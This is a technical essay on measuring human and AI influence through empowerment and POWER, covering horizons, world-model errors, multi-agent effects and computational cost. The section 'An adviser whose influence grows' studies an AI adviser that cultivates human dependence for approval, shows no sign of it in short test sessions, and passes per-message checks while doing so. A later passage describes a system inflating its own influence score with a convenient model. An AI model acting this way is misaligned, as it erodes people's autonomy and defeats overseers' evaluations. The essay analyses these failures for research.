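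At γ = 0.99, the high values had moved to a few cells near the middle of the maze. Two junctions with the same number of exits were no longer equivalent, because the far corner was at least ten steps from one, while every cell was within seven steps of the other. A larger grid of 220 cells with an irregular outline showed the same shift from local junctions at γ = 0.1 to central cells at γ = 0.99. Ji and colleagues found a similar shift for potential empowerment in a room divided by a wall with a door. In one layout, the middle of each half scored highly at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.95 the high values were near the door.

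The maze maps colour each cell relative to the highest and lowest values at the same γ, so they show the order of the cells but not the size of the gaps. At γ = 0.99 the gaps must be small, because an agent can walk to a better-placed cell d steps away and carry on from there. This secures at least γ^d of that cell's POWER, or about 90 per cent for ten steps. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell in the 5×5 grid approaches the expected maximum of 25 draws, which is 25/26, or about 0.96. POWER therefore saturates too, but more gently than n-step empowerment, since small differences remain at any γ below 1.

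The absolute values rose with γ in all of these experiments, because a more patient agent has time to reach better cells. An assessor who raises γ between reports will therefore record a gain in influence even if nobody's influence has changed.

### Tuning by trial and error

Robotics researchers tend to choose the horizon by experiment. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, informally looked for the shortest horizon that produced the behaviour they wanted in each task. They warn that the horizon, the length of a step and the amount of added noise depend on one another, so researchers have to choose all three together for each task.

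To limit the number of action sequences, they also held each action constant for several simulation steps. This changes what the result measures as well as how much computation it takes. If Q had to keep the same answer for five years at a time, a ten-year horizon would contain only two decisions, and Q's 10 bits would drop to 2, the same as P's.

Fourteen years later the problem is still open. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a controller that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again, looking for plans that give it the most control over where it ends up. A simulated one-legged robot, dropped from a height, righted itself and settled into a crouch. In a task where the controller had to swing up a pole on a cart, the best version kept the pole upright 81 per cent of the time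 after the swing-up, with no reward for doing so. But the results were highly sensitive to the planning horizon, and a longer horizon was not always better. Chung and colleagues say this difficulty affects empowerment-based control generally. Some of the sensitivity may come from their approximation, which treats the robot's dynamics as linear around the planned path and probably becomes less accurate the further ahead the controller plans.

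Someone measuring human influence has no independent way to check the choice of horizon, whereas the designer of a pole-balancing robot can see whether the pole stays up. An assessor who adjusts the horizon until the result looks right is therefore assuming the answer that the measurement was supposed to provide.

### An adviser whose influence grows

A measurement can also go out of date because the relationship it describes changes. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person and an AI adviser that can only send messages. The *influence coefficient* ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done anyway. In Oberman's example, a driver at first checks an assistant's directions, stops checking because the directions are usually right, and a year later couldn't find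 the way alone.

After each round the coefficient changes by the rule

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. A plain, helpful answer has η = 0, while a flattering message or one that encourages dependence has a higher η. The factor 1 − ε slows the growth as ε approaches 1.

The adviser seeks approval. A message that cultivates reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer and earns 0.1 less approval. But people who already rely on the adviser second-guess it less, so each round also brings an approval bonus equal to ε. In Oberman's main example, a cultivating message has η = 0.01, reliance doesn't fade within a session, the adviser discounts by γ = 0.95 per round, and every session starts at ε = 0.

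Cultivating reliance in the first round therefore lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. In a fifteen-round session, the discounted gains from the fourteen later rounds total 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. A sixteenth round brings the total to 0.102, so the optimal adviser cultivates reliance in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round ones.

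The harm doesn't increase sharply at that point. In a sixteen-round session, cultivating is worthwhile only in the first round, so ε rises to 0.01 and stays there. Without resets, however, Oberman's formulas imply that the same adviser would keep cultivating for 64 rounds, until about 47 per cent of the person's behaviour followed its advice. With γ = 0.99, that figure is about 90 per cent.

In the example, the person can do a hard, valuable task or an easy, worthless one, and the adviser's working messages push towards the easy one. Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says, which here is a fraction 1 − ε of the full value. On the first day, ε is zero and the person has lost nothing. Oberman proves that no limit calculated from the starting ε alone, ignoring the adviser's horizon, can rule out an almost total loss later. Checking that each message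 shifts behaviour by no more than the current ε doesn't help either. No message can exceed that limit, so the check always passes, even as ε grows.

A longer time horizon alone would not catch this loss. Oberman's measure of the person's power already covers an unlimited, discounted future, but it holds ε at today's value. To predict the loss, an assessor would have to include the growth of reliance in the world model. Otherwise, they could detect it only by measuring again later. Short tests could also mislead, since an adviser that adapts to session length would show no sign of cultivating reliance in a fifteen-round session.

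The model is very simple, and Oberman calls the rule for ε a caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, and it represents trust in different areas of life as one number. The exact switch from fifteen to sixteen depends on the chosen costs. The length of the relationship probably matters more generally, because any adviser that gives up approval now to gain influence later needs enough time to make up the loss.

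### Ways to choose

One option is to base the horizon on a decision that someone has to make. If the council will review the officials' posts in four years, four years is a natural horizon for comparing P and Q. For an AI system, the horizon might be the time until its operators can next change or withdraw it. But a step taken in year three may close off options in year six without affecting the four-year figure. The date may also depend on the influence being measured, since people who have lost enough influence may be unable to hold the review. In Oberman's model, reliance built up before a review also carries over unless something resets it.

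An assessor can avoid committing to one date by calculating the measure at many horizons and publishing the whole curve. If one party leads at every horizon, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice. If the curves cross, as they do for P and Q at two years, readers can at least see what they disagree about. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that short-term and long-term empowerment generally call for different actions, and they suggest that an agent trying to survive should seek empowerment on several timescales at once. But anyone who has to act on a curve must still decide how much weight to give each part, and for P and Q those weights determine who ranks higher. The long end of the curve is also the least reliable and takes the most computation, because model errors and computing requirements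 grow with the horizon.

Schneider and colleagues turn such a curve into one number by adding up empowerment over all horizons, multiplying the weight by a factor λ for each further step. When they trained agents on a grid, the results depended strongly on the choice of a single horizon but hardly at all on λ, so they fixed λ at 0.95. The choice of λ does matter when comparing parties. If the sum has no cut-off, P's share of the officials' influence is 50 per cent at λ = 0.5 and 9 per cent at λ = 0.95.

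A *soft horizon* addresses another weakness of the cut-off, which is that all final states count equally, even those from which nothing further is possible. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, show the effect in a game based on Pac-Man, where three ghosts chase a player through a maze. With ordinary empowerment, the player didn't try to escape, because being caught within the horizon counted as one more reachable outcome. Planning four steps ahead instead of one didn't help. They instead calculate the first n steps exactly and add a rough forecast of what could follow in another m steps. The player survived longer even with m = 1, and longer still with larger values of m.

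But someone then has to choose m, the number of steps of rough forecast, and that choice can change the player's preferred strategy. In another of their tests, a box blocks a doorway and the player gets four moves, with no stated goal. With m = 3, the player nearly always pushed the box, either to one side of the door or into the doorway. With m = 5, the player stood next to the box without moving it in 93 per cent of cases, because this kept both sides open and gave 38 reachable states instead of 31.

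Finally, an assessor can measure influence at every moment and add up the results. In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power at each moment into a score and have an AI system maximise the discounted sum of these scores. The method requires two discount factors, one for how far ahead people's goals count and one for how much their later power counts.

A plain sum of bits would also let the system take power away from people now in exchange for giving them more later. Two years at 2 bits each add up to 4, and so does a year at 0 followed by a year at 4. Heitzig and Potham therefore transform the score so that a bad period weighs more. With one of the settings they allow, a single person with w bits gets a score of −1/4^w. Ignoring the discount, the two steady years then score higher, with a total of −0.125 compared with −1.004 for the uneven years. This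 protects people in the meantime, but the result is no longer in bits, and how strong to make the protection is a value judgment.

The larger problem with discounted sums is that they give late losses almost no weight. Oberman describes a world with a good state worth 1 per round and a bad state worth 0, from which there is no return. Suppose an adviser has a 5 per cent chance in each round of steering the person into the bad state. After 60 rounds, the chance that the person is still in the good state is below 5 per cent. Yet with γ = 0.9, the loss calculated at the start is only 31 per cent of the total value, because most of it comes late and is heavily discounted. If the assessor instead recalculates the value at each later date, from the state the person has reached by then, and compares it with the original value, the expected loss approaches 100 per cent. This comparison works only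 if the assessor has kept the original figure and still uses the same partition and discount factor.

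## Obtaining a model of the world and of the other agents

The partition and the horizon determine which consequences count, but the assessor still has to find out what the consequences would be. Watching the officials isn't enough, because it shows only the actions they took. If P has painted every bridge red, the town's records don't show whether the paint store's three tins of other colours are full or dried out years ago. P has 2 bits of influence if they are full and none if they have dried out.

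All the measures depend on what an agent could do. The agent never takes most of these possible actions, so a world model is needed to predict their consequences.

### What data can and can't identify

Even when Q's recorded decisions vary, they can give a wrong estimate of Q's influence. Say Q approved half of the proposed roads, and the builders built exactly those. The mutual information between decision and result is 1 bit. But perhaps Q approved exactly the roads for which a landowner had already paid the builders, who would have ignored a refusal. Q's influence is then zero. Learning about the payments isn't enough to show this, because the records contain no year in which Q refused a road that a landowner had paid for. Q would have to decide by coin toss for a few years to create such cases.

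Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyGoal* that a world model trained on expert behaviour can predict well while ignoring the action it receives. If experts nearly always do the same thing in a given situation, the model can simply learn what usually happens next. They tested models trained on a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target. The experts in the training data head for the block whenever they are far from it. The models did badly when the agent had to steer around the block instead, although every position and every movement was familiar on its own. Performance also dropped for predictors that received the true positions instead of images, so poor vision doesn't fully explain the failure.

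A model that ignores actions is the worst kind for measuring influence, because it gives every agent an empowerment of zero. Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal this fault. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) explains that training measures the error only for the action the agent took, whereas planning compares that action with its alternatives.

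A direct test of whether a model predicts the effects of actions correctly is to change an action slightly and compare the predicted change in the result with the true one. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, did this for two simulated robot tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg. They trained one model on an expert's runs and another on runs with random noise added to the expert's actions, using 100,000 interactions for each model. The two models predicted states about equally well. But the model trained with noise was more accurate about the effects of actions, by about 16 per cent in the cube task and about 48 per cent in the peg task.

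The noise serves the same purpose as Q's coin tosses, and an institution could add a little of it to routine decisions. But it mainly reveals the effects of actions close to the usual ones, so the assessor would learn little from it about tins that P never opens. The test also requires restarting from exactly the same situation, which Gaggar and colleagues could do only because they worked in simulation, whereas nobody can rerun a town's year with the opposite decision.

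### How much a small error matters

In the earlier example, the builders carry out Q's decision 90 per cent of the time, which leaves Q with 0.53 bits. An assessor whose model puts the rate at 99 per cent reports 0.92 bits, which is 73 per cent too high, and gives P 69 per cent of the total instead of 79. This mistake is easy to make because, at a true rate of 90 per cent, there is still a 35 per cent chance that the builders carry out ten decisions in a row. Q makes one decision a year, so it would take 29 years for the chance that the builders had carried out every decision to fall below 5 per cent.

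Over many steps, such errors add up. Oberman uses a standard bound on the damage. It measures the error per step by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Take two processes that start in the same state, with rewards between 0 and 1. If their probabilities for the next action and state never differ by more than κ, whatever has happened before, then their values differ by at most

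κ/(1−γ)².

The bound has a square because a longer horizon includes more rewards that can be wrong and gives the processes more chances to diverge before the later rewards. Counting steps from zero, the chance that they have diverged by the reward at step t is at most (t+1)κ, and each reward can then be wrong by at most 1. Summing these errors with weights γ^t gives the bound.

| γ | Largest possible value | Bound for κ = 0.01 | Sharper bound |
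|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

At γ = 0.99 the bound is useless, because all values already lie between 0 and 100. The last column uses the fact that the processes can diverge for the first time only once, so the chance that they have diverged is at most 1 − 0.99^(t+1). A much tighter bound isn't possible without further assumptions. Suppose a world gives a reward of 1 per step but has a 1 per cent chance at each step of ending in permanent ruin. A model that omits the ruin gives a value of 100, while the true value is about 50. Over a horizon of a century, someone who overlooks a 1 per cent yearly risk of irreversible loss can therefore overstate what people have by a factor of two.

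The bound also applies to optimal values if κ holds for every action the agent could take, but past behaviour can't confirm that it does. The rescaling in the definition of POWER turns the bound into κ/(1−γ), which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9. P and Q differ by 0.13 in POWER, so errors of 0.1 in opposite directions could reverse their order.

### Forecasts many steps ahead

The bound describes the worst case, and the actual growth of errors depends on the world. If each step adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor L, the total after H steps is ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1). With L = 1.1, that is about 16ε after ten steps and more than 1,100ε after fifty. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10ε. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same exponential growth for worlds that amplify differences. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models. One model's error started low and then grew exponentially,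 while the errors of the other three grew less. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, measured this growth in a simulated company. Their models read the company's history and planned actions, then forecast its cash, subscribers, enterprise customers' seats and open issues. The table gives accuracy scores, where higher is better.

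| Method | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest figures | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| Predict one step, feed the result back in, repeat | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| List the changes from all actions in one pass | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

Wang and colleagues' one-pass method loses 12 points over ten steps, compared with 22 for the step-by-step method. In another test, they inserted a false fact, a cash loss of $5,000 a week, into the starting description. This lowered a step-by-step model's score by 11.1 points on average and the one-pass model's by 1.7. There are other remedies, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that none eliminates the problem. One is to correct the forecast regularly with new observations, but an assessor looking twenty years ahead has no such observations.

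Repeating the latest figures, the top row of the table, scores 90 at one step but is useless for measuring influence, because as a world model it implies that nothing the managers do makes any difference. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether forecasts follow the actions. They continued the same company history under three plans (aggressive growth, cost cutting and a control) and checked whether each forecast was closer to the outcome of its own plan than to the outcomes of the other two. Only the one-pass model did significantly better than a forecast that ignored the choice of plan. Two models that worked directly from the raw history had average accuracy above 80, so an assessor could have trusted them to predict the company's cash, but they did worse than the forecast that ignored the plan and could not have been trusted to measure the managers' influence.

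### Lucky errors and missing options

Taking the maximum of flawed estimates biases the result upward. After ten yearly decisions, Q can have produced any of 1,024 road networks. Suppose they all serve some goal equally well, and the assessor estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error. The errors average out across the networks, but the assessor takes the highest estimate as the optimal value, and that estimate has the largest upward error. With about 1,000 networks, it is on average about 3.2 standard errors too high.

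The bias is only about one standard error for P's four colours, so data of the same quality overstates Q's influence more than P's. It grows slowly with the number of options, reaching about 4.9 standard errors for a million. Empowerment has a related problem, because chance differences in the data can make actions with identical effects look distinct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same danger for agents that plan inside a flawed model, since more planning gives them more chances to exploit its errors. Estimating the chosen option again with fresh data removes the bias for that option.

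Omitting options from the model can lower the result but not raise it, because a maximum over some of the options can't exceed the maximum over all of them. If the store has a fifth tin that the assessor doesn't know about, P has log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, but the assessor reports 2. Similarly, the model may include Q's ability to commission roads but overlook that Q may be able to commission a ferry too. Omitting obstacles can raise the result, as overlooking the risk of ruin did.

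There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. The upward bias shrinks as the assessor collects more data, but more data about known options do not reveal unknown ones. Missing options probably matter most for the party that is best at finding new ones. If that party is an AI system, the assessor will tend to understate its influence relative to people's.

### When the outcome depends on someone else

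An official's influence can also depend on what the other official does, which even a perfect model of the town would not determine. Suppose a lamp on the bridge has one switch in P's office and one in Q's, wired like the two switches on a staircase. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up (the XOR rule). If P knows that Q's switch is down, P controls the lamp completely and has 1 bit of influence over it. If Q sets the switch at random and P can't see it, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever P does, so P has 0 bits. The same holds for Q with the roles reversed.

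| Situation | P (bits) | Q (bits) | Sum | Both acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's setting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both choose at random, unseen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q's switch stays down, P chooses at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Together the officials always control one lamp, which is 1 bit of influence. Their separate figures can add up to more or less than that, and when both are zero, the influence shares are undefined. The same mismatch occurs in voting. In a majority vote among three people, where each expects the other two to vote at random, each voter has 0.19 bits of influence. The three figures add up to 0.57 bits, although the voters together fully determine the outcome, which is 1 bit. In a large electorate, each voter has almost no influence, even though the voters together still decide the outcome.

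An assessor therefore can't determine whether humanity has kept its influence just by adding up the influence of individuals. As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham mention measuring what a group could attain for its collective goals. But treating the group as a single agent assumes that its members can coordinate, which they often can't.

### Expected, strategic and worst-case responses

The most common approach is to predict how the other agents will behave and treat them as part of the environment. If Q leaves the switch down 90 per cent of the time, P has 0.53 bits of influence, the same as an official whose builders reverse one decision in ten.

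In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study how an AI system affects people it does not serve. In their simulations, an assistant moves boxes around a 5×5 grid to help a user, while a bystander pursues its own goals. They measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps and compared it with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

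Both extremes come from assistants that could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 96 per cent when the assistant inferred the user's goal and worked towards it, and 27 per cent when it maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the second figure was lower because the empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander moved at random. The calculation already allowed for these movements, so the assistant gained little by stopping them. If they are right, the bystander might have fared worse under a more accurate model than under this assumption, which was made for convenience.

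The percentages also depend on two other choices. First, the bystander follows a fixed route planner and never adapts, whereas a real person might avoid the assistant or complain. Second, the assistant is compared with a random one. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant.

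A strategic model lets the other agents respond. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats the other agents' actions as noise on each agent's channel. Each agent in turn picks the probability distribution over its actions that gives it the most empowerment against that noise. This repeats until they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can gain by changing its own distribution. Two pendulums joined by a tendon cooperated when their strengths were similar, but the stronger came to dominate when they were unequal.

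The lamp shows why an equilibrium may not determine who has control. If P chooses at random, Q gets no bits whatever it does, so it loses nothing by leaving the switch down, and P then has the whole bit. If the roles are reversed, Q has the whole bit. If both choose at random, neither has any. All three cases are equilibria, and they give the three possible answers to who controls the lamp. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem under certain conditions by approximating the dynamics as linear, but their method still assumes that everyone is trying to maximise their own empowerment.

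The most cautious option is to assume the worst. Oberman defines a person's *guaranteed value* for a goal u as

W_u = max over the person's policies of min over the other party's behaviour of the value under u.

In this definition, the person commits to a policy, which may be random, and the other party then responds as harmfully as it can. If P wants the lamp on and Q could do anything, P's best policy is to toss a coin, which guarantees a 50 per cent chance of success as long as Q can't see the result before acting. If P knew that Q's switch was down, P would be certain of success.

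Oberman presents the minimum as a moral choice. It follows the republican idea of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit developed, that someone who could interfere with you at will has power over you even if they never use it. The minimum is also practical, since the assessor needs to know only what the other party can do. Its drawback is that hardly anyone can guarantee anything against everybody else at once, since any driver could block the bridge and any builder could refuse to work.

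A reasonable compromise is to assume the worst about the party whose intentions are in doubt, such as an AI system, and to assume that everyone else behaves as expected. The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure partly does this. In their model, people plan for the worst action that the AI system hasn't ruled out by a commitment, while holding ordinary expectations about other people. The measure then scores how often those plans succeed given what the AI system actually does.

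### How well models predict people

When the other agents are people, a model of them has to predict their behaviour, and such predictions are still poor for individuals. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of social science experiments. Given part of a person's record, Chiron predicted the withheld answers with a mean accuracy of 0.504 across 29 areas of behaviour, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for the general-purpose models they tested.

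Forecasts for groups were better. Chiron predicted the direction of an effect correctly 90.5 per cent of the time in experiments it had not seen in training. Its average error in the size of an effect was 0.224 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for the general-purpose models. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large, so Chiron's average error is about as big as a small effect.

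Ye and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with general-purpose models to simulated people being too similar. This inflates measured influence. Suppose Q leaves the lamp switch down 70 per cent of the time, but the simulated Q does so 95 per cent of the time. P then appears to have 0.71 bits of influence instead of 0.12. Simulations that exaggerate the effects of persuasion would similarly overstate the influence of anyone who relies on it.

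Chiron was trained on people's answers, mostly about their ordinary lives. Measuring influence also requires predicting what people would do with powers they have never used, in pursuit of goals they don't have. Better averages would not solve this deeper problem.

### Unlabelled buttons and long menus

People can't use options they don't understand. If a remote control has 1,000 unlabeled buttons, each of which reliably produces a different outcome, its holder has an empowerment of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because empowerment depends only on what the buttons do. But a holder who presses a button at random attains any particular goal with probability 1/1,000. With each outcome as a goal and ζ = 2, their goal-attainment power is log₂(1,000 × 1/1,000²), or about −10 bits. Labels would raise it to about +10 bits for someone who never presses the wrong button.

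In a smaller example from the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham, a robot can do task A or task B for a person who has two buttons. If the robot commits to a meaning for each button and the person makes no mistakes, the paper's measure gives the person 1 bit. If the robot keeps the meanings secret, the person can only guess and gets −1 bit, which is less than the 0 bits they get if the robot ignores the buttons and simply does A. Empowerment is the same whether the person knows the meanings or not, as long as the robot reacts to the buttons in the same way.

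Not knowing what each action does is a less serious problem over a long horizon. Someone who has a few years to experiment and can undo each action can learn the effects themselves, but not if the first action is irreversible.

Even with labels, people make mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person facing k options picks the intended one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Because of these mistakes, goal-attainment power peaks at a certain number of options, which is very sensitive to β. With ζ = 2, the peak is at about 6 options for β = 2, 19 for β = 3 and 54 for β = 4.

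An error in β makes the measurement worse by more than it makes the menu worse. Suppose an AI system estimates β at 4 when the true value is 3, and offers 54 options. It computes that the person has 3.8 bits of influence, but the true figure is 2.0. The best menu would have given 2.4 bits, so the person loses only 0.4 bits, while the reported figure is 1.8 bits too high.

The formula also treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen, which makes long menus look worse than they often are. Most people can find a name in an alphabetical list of 10,000. The rate of mistakes also depends on the situation, not only on the person. For example, if someone presses the wrong one of two buttons 10 per cent of the time, and the robot acts only when they confirm their choice, it eventually does the right thing about 99 per cent of the time. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version, asking for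 one confirmation is best for a fairly patient person with that error rate.

Knowing β may still not determine what a person will do. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which someone can stay in a good state, earning 1 per step, or leave it permanently. Staying is worth more to people who expect to keep choosing it, so they are more likely to stay than people who doubt they will. At β ≈ 0.275, the equations have three solutions, in which the person stays with probability 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72. An assessor would need another reason to prefer one of them.

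This freedom is dangerous when the system that builds the model also gains from a high score. Heitzig and Potham's warning about "convenient" models applies here, because overestimating β is easier than helping anyone make better choices. They limit the damage by having the AI system favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one, which gives it less opportunity to exploit errors in its model. This doesn't correct the reported figure, though. That would require someone other than the system's developer to estimate β from how people actually choose.

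Such an estimate can also change the behaviour it describes. If an AI system predicts that people will ignore an option and therefore stops offering it, nobody will choose it, and the data will match the prediction. Heitzig and Potham suggest using the model to predict what people would do if the system did not act on the prediction. This too is a prediction about actions that never happen, so it can't be checked against the records.

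## Computing the measures exactly, and where that stops being possible

If an assessor has a model of the town with every transition probability correct, the rest of the calculation for P and Q is simple arithmetic. In larger worlds, the calculation itself becomes difficult, and researchers have proved that some versions of the problem have no fast general method.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

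An agent can distribute probability among its actions in infinitely many ways, so a program can't find the maximum that defines empowerment by trying them all. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972, starts from a guess and improves it. In the version that *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* gives, a program does the following:

1. Make all actions equally likely.
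2. Work out the probability p(y) of each outcome y under the current action probabilities.
3. For each action a, calculate d(a) = Σ p(y|a) log₂ [ p(y|a) / p(y) ]. This is large if the action leads to outcomes that are otherwise rare.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average of d(a) over the actions, which is the current estimate of empowerment, has almost stopped changing.

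Suppose the builders never build a road if Q says no, and if Q says yes, they run out of money half the time and build nothing. If both answers are equally likely, a road appears in a quarter of cases. "No" always leads to an empty plot, which has an overall probability of 0.75, so its d is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. For "yes", d is ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208. The average over the two answers is 0.311 bits.

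The program now multiplies the probability of "no" by 2^0.415, which gives 0.667, and the probability of "yes" by 2^0.208, which gives 0.577. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.536 for "no" and 0.464 for "yes". The same steps produce the next rows of the table.

| Updates | Chance of "yes" | d for "no" | d for "yes" | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
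| 1 | 46.4% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 42.6% | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 40.0% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Every estimate is a lower bound, because it is the mutual information for one particular distribution. The largest d in each row is an upper bound, by a standard result in information theory. After three updates, Q's empowerment therefore lies between 0.321 and 0.345 bits, and the assessor can stop once the bounds are close enough.

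Skipping the updates and treating all actions as equally likely would have made little difference here, but it can greatly underestimate empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. If all 100 are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.08 bits, although the agent can choose between two outcomes and so has 1 bit of empowerment.

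A single update corrects this. In any world without chance, the first update makes all reachable outcomes equally likely, so the estimate becomes the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes and then stays the same. The assessor can therefore count those outcomes instead of running the algorithm.

### Too many sequences

For a horizon of several steps, the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as one action. An agent with 10 actions per step has 10²⁰ possible sequences over 20 steps. Listing them at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years, and a computer a thousand times faster could list sequences only three steps longer in the same time.

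The version for continuous states needs more computation because it compares every sequence with every other. The number of operations in each update therefore grows with the square of the number of sequences, to at least 10⁴⁰ in this example. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, considered the algorithm too computationally demanding for a robot to run while moving, and proposed an approximation instead.

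When each action has only one possible result, a program can find every reachable outcome without trying every sequence of actions. On the 5×5 grid, an agent with five actions has about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps, but they end in only 25 different cells. The program can keep a list of the cells reached so far and add their neighbours at each step, which takes at most 125 look-ups per step, or 2,500 in total. This works because two paths that meet in the same cell have the same possible continuations, so the program needs to follow only one of them.

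When the model is too large even for this, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, estimate the value instead of computing it exactly. They try a random selection of sequences and count the states those sequences reach.

The shortcut fails when chance is involved. Each sequence then leads to a probability distribution over cells, and two sequences rarely produce exactly the same one, so the program can rarely merge them. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* gives a reason to think that this difficulty is real. It covers *Markov decision processes*, which are planning problems where an agent's actions have uncertain results and the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent sees the state at every step, a program can find the best policy in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows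 no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees nothing and must fix its actions in advance, the problem is *NP-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

That theorem is about planning for a goal, not empowerment, but it suggests that the original definition of empowerment, which also fixes all actions in advance, is not easy to compute even though it is simple to state.

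### One planning problem per goal

Average optimal value can be computed without enumerating every sequence because the agent sees the state and reacts to it. The best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so a program needs to store only one number per state.

For a single reward function, a common method is *value iteration*. The program starts by setting every state's value to zero. In each sweep, it replaces each state's value with the state's reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state under the best action. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Reducing that error a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99.

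In a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a sweep takes up to 10 million multiplications, because each action in each state could lead to any of the 1,000 states. For 1,000 sampled reward functions at γ = 0.9, the total is about 660 billion. A computer that does 10 billion per second needs about a minute to compute the POWER of all 1,000 states. The result is still an average over a sample of reward functions. An exact average over a continuous distribution requires a formula, such as k/(k+1) for k independent uniform rewards, which exists only in simple cases.

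For goal-attainment power, Heitzig and Potham use *backward induction* in small worlds where no state can recur. Including the date in each state's description guarantees this. The program starts with the final states, where each goal is either attained or not, and works back towards the present. In each state, it calculates how good each action looks to each person for each goal, and from this how likely the person is to choose it, allowing for mistakes. It then calculates how likely each goal is to be attained given what everyone does, and adds up the results over the goals.

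Most of the computation comes from "what everyone does", because the program has to go through every combination of actions. Suppose there are 1,000 states, three people with 20 goals each, and an AI system, and that each person and the AI system have five actions. Each state then has 5⁴ = 625 combinations of actions, and going through them for every state, person and goal takes 37.5 million calculations. With ten people, each state has 5¹¹ combinations, or about 49 million, and the total is nearly 10 trillion calculations. The computation grows exponentially with the number of people, much as computing empowerment grows exponentially with the number of time steps. A program can avoid this if the model shows that most people don't affect one another.

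### A hundred yes/no facts

All these methods need a list of states. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) gives the running time of planning for a problem stored as a table, with an entry for every combination of present state, next state and action, so polynomial time means polynomial in the size of that table.

If the town has 100 places where a road may or may not exist, it has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, states. A computer that visited 10¹⁸ states per second would take 40,000 years to visit them all. With two actions, the table would have about 3 × 10⁶⁰ entries. Describing a real town would take far more than 100 yes/no facts, and describing the future of humanity would take even more.

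Nobody would write down such a table, because a few rules can describe the same world. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sand castle. Each state is described by two facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. One rule is that an attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Each further fact adds a few rules but doubles the number of states. The amount of computation therefore depends on whether a program can work directly from the rules, without going through the states one by one.

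### What complexity theory rules out

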